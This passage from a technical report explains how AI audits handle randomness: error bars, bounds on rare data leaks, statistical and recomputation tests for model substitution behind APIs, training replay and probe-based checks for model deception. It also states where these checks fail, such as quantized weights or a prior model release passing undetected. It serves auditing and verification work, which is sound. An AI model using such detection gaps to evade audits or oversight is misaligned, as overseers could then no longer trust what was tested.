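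A statistical report must also give the standard error and state which sources of randomness that error covers. For the worked example with ten answers per question, the reported result would be "50%, with a standard error of 0.9 points for these questions and 4.1 for new ones". If a second laboratory tests the same weights in the same way on the same questions, the two scores should differ by less than about 2.6 points 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests a difference in the setup, and if both laboratories publish their results for each question, they can see which questions produce the gap.

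## What each source does to audits

An audit is a check, usually by someone other than the developer, of whether a claim about an AI system is true. Suppose an auditor tests a customer-support model and never sees it reveal another customer's data. The auditor could then make any of these claims:

- *Weights:* a model with exactly these weights almost never reveals such data.
- *Service:* the company's support service almost never reveals it.
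- *Recipe:* models trained in this way almost never reveal it.

The same test result supports the three claims to very different degrees, because different sources of randomness can overturn each one.

| Source | Can it overturn a claim about the weights? | About the service? | About the recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | No | Only if the company retrains the model | Yes |
| Minibatch order | No | Only if the company trains the model again or further | Yes |
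| Dropout | Only if it stays on after training | Only if it stays on, or the company trains further | Yes |
| Choice of output tokens | Yes, if the auditor saw too few answers | Yes, if the auditor saw too few answers | Yes, if the auditor saw too few answers from each model |
| Rounding differences | Rarely, and mainly for one exact answer | Rarely, and mainly for one exact answer | Yes, because training can amplify them |

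Rounding matters if an audit's claim is about one exact answer, such as "with greedy decoding, the model refuses this request", and two tokens are nearly tied where the refusal begins.

A service also includes a system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), filters and decoding settings. The company can change any of these, or the weights, after the audit.

As with evaluation scores, supporting a claim about a training recipe requires testing several models trained with it. An auditor who tested only one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek models could have badly misjudged the recipe.

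### When the model changes

An auditor can identify a set of weights by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single bit changes the hash. If a developer retrains or fine-tunes the model, the hash no longer matches, and the audit describes the old weights. Many of its findings may still hold for the new ones, but someone has to check. The one-bit experiment showed that, for image classifiers, a finding about an average can carry over even when a finding about a particular input doesn't.

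The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), lets some evidence carry over. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must have outside evaluators test a model unless they can't find any or the model is already proven comparably safe. To count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a new model has to meet three conditions:

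- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- Its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- There are no known differences, for example in design or behaviour, that would materially raise the risk.

It takes many runs to make the margin of error negligible. If each model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the agent tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, running each model once leaves a margin of ±4.2 points on the difference between their scores. Reducing it to ±1 point takes 18 runs of each model. The last condition covers only known differences, so a retrained model might meet it just because nobody has looked for a rare fault.

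### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model reveals private data with probability p in each conversation. The chance of seeing no leak in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the auditor sees no leak in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound is 0.1%. A service with a million similar conversations a day could still leak data 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million conversations without a leak.

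The rule fails if the trials share something that determines the outcome. Suppose the 3,000 conversations consist of 100 randomly chosen prompts with 30 answers each. If certain prompts always cause a leak and the others never do, the 30 answers to a prompt count as one trial, so n is 100 and the bound is 3%. If 1% of prompts cause leaks, the auditor has a 37% chance of sampling none of them. If leaks occur at random regardless of the prompt, the bound is 0.1%. Real cases lie between these two extremes.

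Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails on different tasks each time. Auditors can tell the difference by running each task several times. For rare failures, though, new prompts are usually more useful than repeated answers to the same prompt.

Repeated greedy answers to one prompt add almost nothing to n, the number of independent trials, and the same is true of sampled answers that share a seed. Liu and Han found copied texts among such samples. When a claim is about a training recipe, each training run counts as one trial. If one model is trained and found safe, the upper bound on the share of unsafe models the recipe produces is 95%. If ten are trained and all ten are safe, the bound is still 26%.

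### Comparing a service's answers with the audited model

A company that has passed an audit could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who has the audited weights can check for this by comparing the service's answers with the audited model's, although the audited model can itself answer the same prompt differently each time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test and recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest company can't recognise them and send them to the audited model.

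Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model. Suppose that at each of 100 positions, the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A genuine answer should contain about 10 of the unlikely tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 25 of them scores (25 − 10)/3 = 5. In real text, the probabilities differ at every position, so the general formula is

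z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is −ln of the probability of the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that sₜ should have if the model wrote the text.

An honest company may use a different temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, every answer in the example would contain about 19 unlikely tokens and score about 3. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch sum to roughly zero. This removes a shift that all the answers share, but a few answers from another model still stand out. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

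Mei and colleagues set the limit by generating answers from the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including various temperatures, repetition penalties and number formats. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. They used the largest of these counts as the limit, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

In tests on 26 ordinary services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the method's highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. The table shows how often the method caught simulated cheating on Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests with answers of up to 400 tokens.

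| Substitute model | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The method almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, in long answers from its developer's platform, even with 400 requests.

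The choice of legitimate configurations determines the balance between false alarms and missed substitutions. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition and presence penalties, the method wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of tests with short answers. Including them lowered the highest rate in that setting to 3.5%. But each added configuration can raise the limit and let more substitutions through. Without the temperature adjustment, the limit had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and the method caught none of the main substitutions in three of the four settings. Two earlier methods, including the rank-based test, also caught none when Mei and colleagues adapted them and calibrated them on the same configurations.

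When few services cheat, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest services than cheats. Suppose 5 of 100 services cheat, and a test catches 69% of cheats with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it flags 3.5 cheats and 4.8 honest services. Repeating the test on new answers removes most false alarms that arise by chance, but not those with a fixed cause. For example, one service that adds its own system prompt failed 99% of tests with long answers.

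A service can also pass an audit without running the original weights. Three services ran Qwen3.8-27B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the method almost never flagged them. If the audit is meant to accept only the original weights, the auditor needs a more sensitive check.

### Recomputing logged tokens

If the auditor also knows the sampling seed, most of the possible variation in the output disappears. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs the logged text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random draws and compares the result with each logged token. It can process the whole text in one forward pass, which is faster than generating it again.

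The refund example shows how the comparison works. vLLM's rule of picking the token with the largest p/q, where q is a random draw, is the same as picking the largest value of

score − T × ln q.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, draws of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and T = 1, the values are 1.59 for looking up the order, 2.61 for escalating and 0.11 for asking a question. If the log shows the agent escalated, the discrepancy is zero. If it shows the agent looked up the order, the discrepancy is 1.02, far more than rounding normally causes. When the service is honest, a discrepancy usually occurs because two values are nearly tied, so it is small. The auditor averages the discrepancies over many tokens and flags the service if the average exceeds a tolerance set from honest runs.

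In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Their method separated a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Over 95% of tokens often still matched after such changes, so each token provided little evidence.

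The tolerance creates the same trade-off as the limit in the statistical test. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues first set the tolerance wide enough to accept honest runs on two GPU types, and the method then missed a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the auditor and provider used the same hardware and software, the method detected that change within a few thousand tokens. One honest program for running the model differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit change did, so the auditor had to accept both or reject both.

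Recomputation is also harder to fool than a simple check of average probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of an altered model so that its average matched the original's. The simpler check then performed close to chance, while recomputation remained accurate. However, many commercial services no longer let users set a seed. Auditors of open models can instead use greedy decoding, which needs no seed.

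A provider could also send a compressed record of its activations. Karvonen and colleagues used these records to detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But matching activations show only that the right model processed the text. The provider could have generated the text some other way and then run it through the model.

With deterministic serving, an auditor can require outputs to match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that settles disputes by rerunning a request and checking that the output is identical. This requires bit-exact arithmetic, because otherwise a harmless rounding difference would look like cheating. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead proposes checking randomly chosen paths through the network. The client recomputes each activation on a path, using the true weights and the activations that feed into it, and accepts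 the output if all the recomputed values match. Full cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

### Replaying training

An auditor can check how a developer made a model by repeating part of its training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code, the data order and all the seeds. The auditor starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training steps up to the next set, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If they match for every stretch of training, and the last set has the same hash as the released model, the weights came from the stated recipe. This doesn't show that the model is safe, or that another seed would give a safe one.

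Seeds alone are not enough to replay a full training run, because training can amplify rounding differences. These differences stay smaller over a short stretch of training. For example, a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that grows by 5% per step reaches about 6 × 10⁻⁹ after 50 steps. An auditor could therefore replay short stretches and accept small differences, but a dishonest developer could hide changes of the same size.

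Fixing the order of every addition removes the need for a tolerance. The log must then include the kernels' settings as well as the software version. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an automatic search for the fastest settings on the same GPU, it chose different settings for one of nine matrix sizes. Another option is for the developer to compute each result with extra digits and, wherever it falls close to a rounding boundary, log whether it was rounded up or down. The auditor then follows the log to round the same way, even if the extra digits differ slightly.

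Replaying all of the training takes as much compute as the original run, so an auditor would normally choose stretches at random. If training has 10,000 stretches and 300 random ones all match, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share that the developer falsified. But if the developer falsified only one stretch, the auditor would have just a 3% chance of finding it.

### Audits that read a model's internals

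According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU code expects companies to give outside evaluators access that can include activations and gradients. The auditor should repeat a finding with either new seeds for the reading tool, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or new training runs of the model, depending on what the finding claims.

| Finding | Repeat with new tool seeds? | Repeat with new training runs? |
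|---|---|---|
| In these weights, a certain SAE feature is active when the model deceives | Yes, if the claim is that any SAE would find it | No |
| These weights have no feature for deception | Yes | No |
| Adding a certain direction to the activations makes this model refuse more often | No, but repeat with new prompts and sampled answers | No |
| Models trained with this recipe represent deception in a single direction | Yes, for each model | Yes |

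A claim that something is absent needs the most repetition. Several SAEs can all miss the same thing, so the auditor should also try other methods. But once an auditor has a particular direction, the effect of that direction on the audited model's weights doesn't depend on which seed produced it. The auditor can usefully compare that effect with the effects of random directions of the same length.

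New tool seeds can't replace new training runs. Suppose an auditor measures how accurately a probe detects deception in models from one recipe, and accuracy varies by 10 points between training runs and another 10 between probes for the same model. With R training runs and S probes for each, the standard error of the average is

√(10²/R + 10²/(RS)).

Nine probes for one model give 10.5 points, while three probes for each of three models give 6.7. An auditor who cannot afford to retrain a large model can limit the claim to the weights tested.

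### What official texts ask

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes reproducibility. It defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. Results must be consistent, not identical, so a second score within the expected error should be enough. A company can show reproducibility by, for example, having the evaluation repeated independently or giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and details of the computing environment.

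Another part is internal validity, which a company can show through "large enough sample sizes" and by "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions and in different environments". The definitions set no number of runs and don't mention retraining with new seeds. They do note that "there may be many different versions of the same model", and they require a comparison between models to use a single version of each.

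The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Those companies can also comply with the law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for the "validity, transparency, and reproducibility of AI evaluations" are "only beginning to emerge". According to Princeton University's comment, the draft lists two sources of variation, the sampling of answers and the choice of questions, and treats the number of trials per question as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers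 want repeated trials to be a basic requirement and use five per task themselves.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as accuracy on the test's own questions and "generalized accuracy" as accuracy on all similar questions. It encourages evaluators to state which one they report.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the AI 800-2 draft and advises outside evaluators to choose enough questions and trials for their budget. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it offers little help to an auditor looking for rare harmful behaviour.
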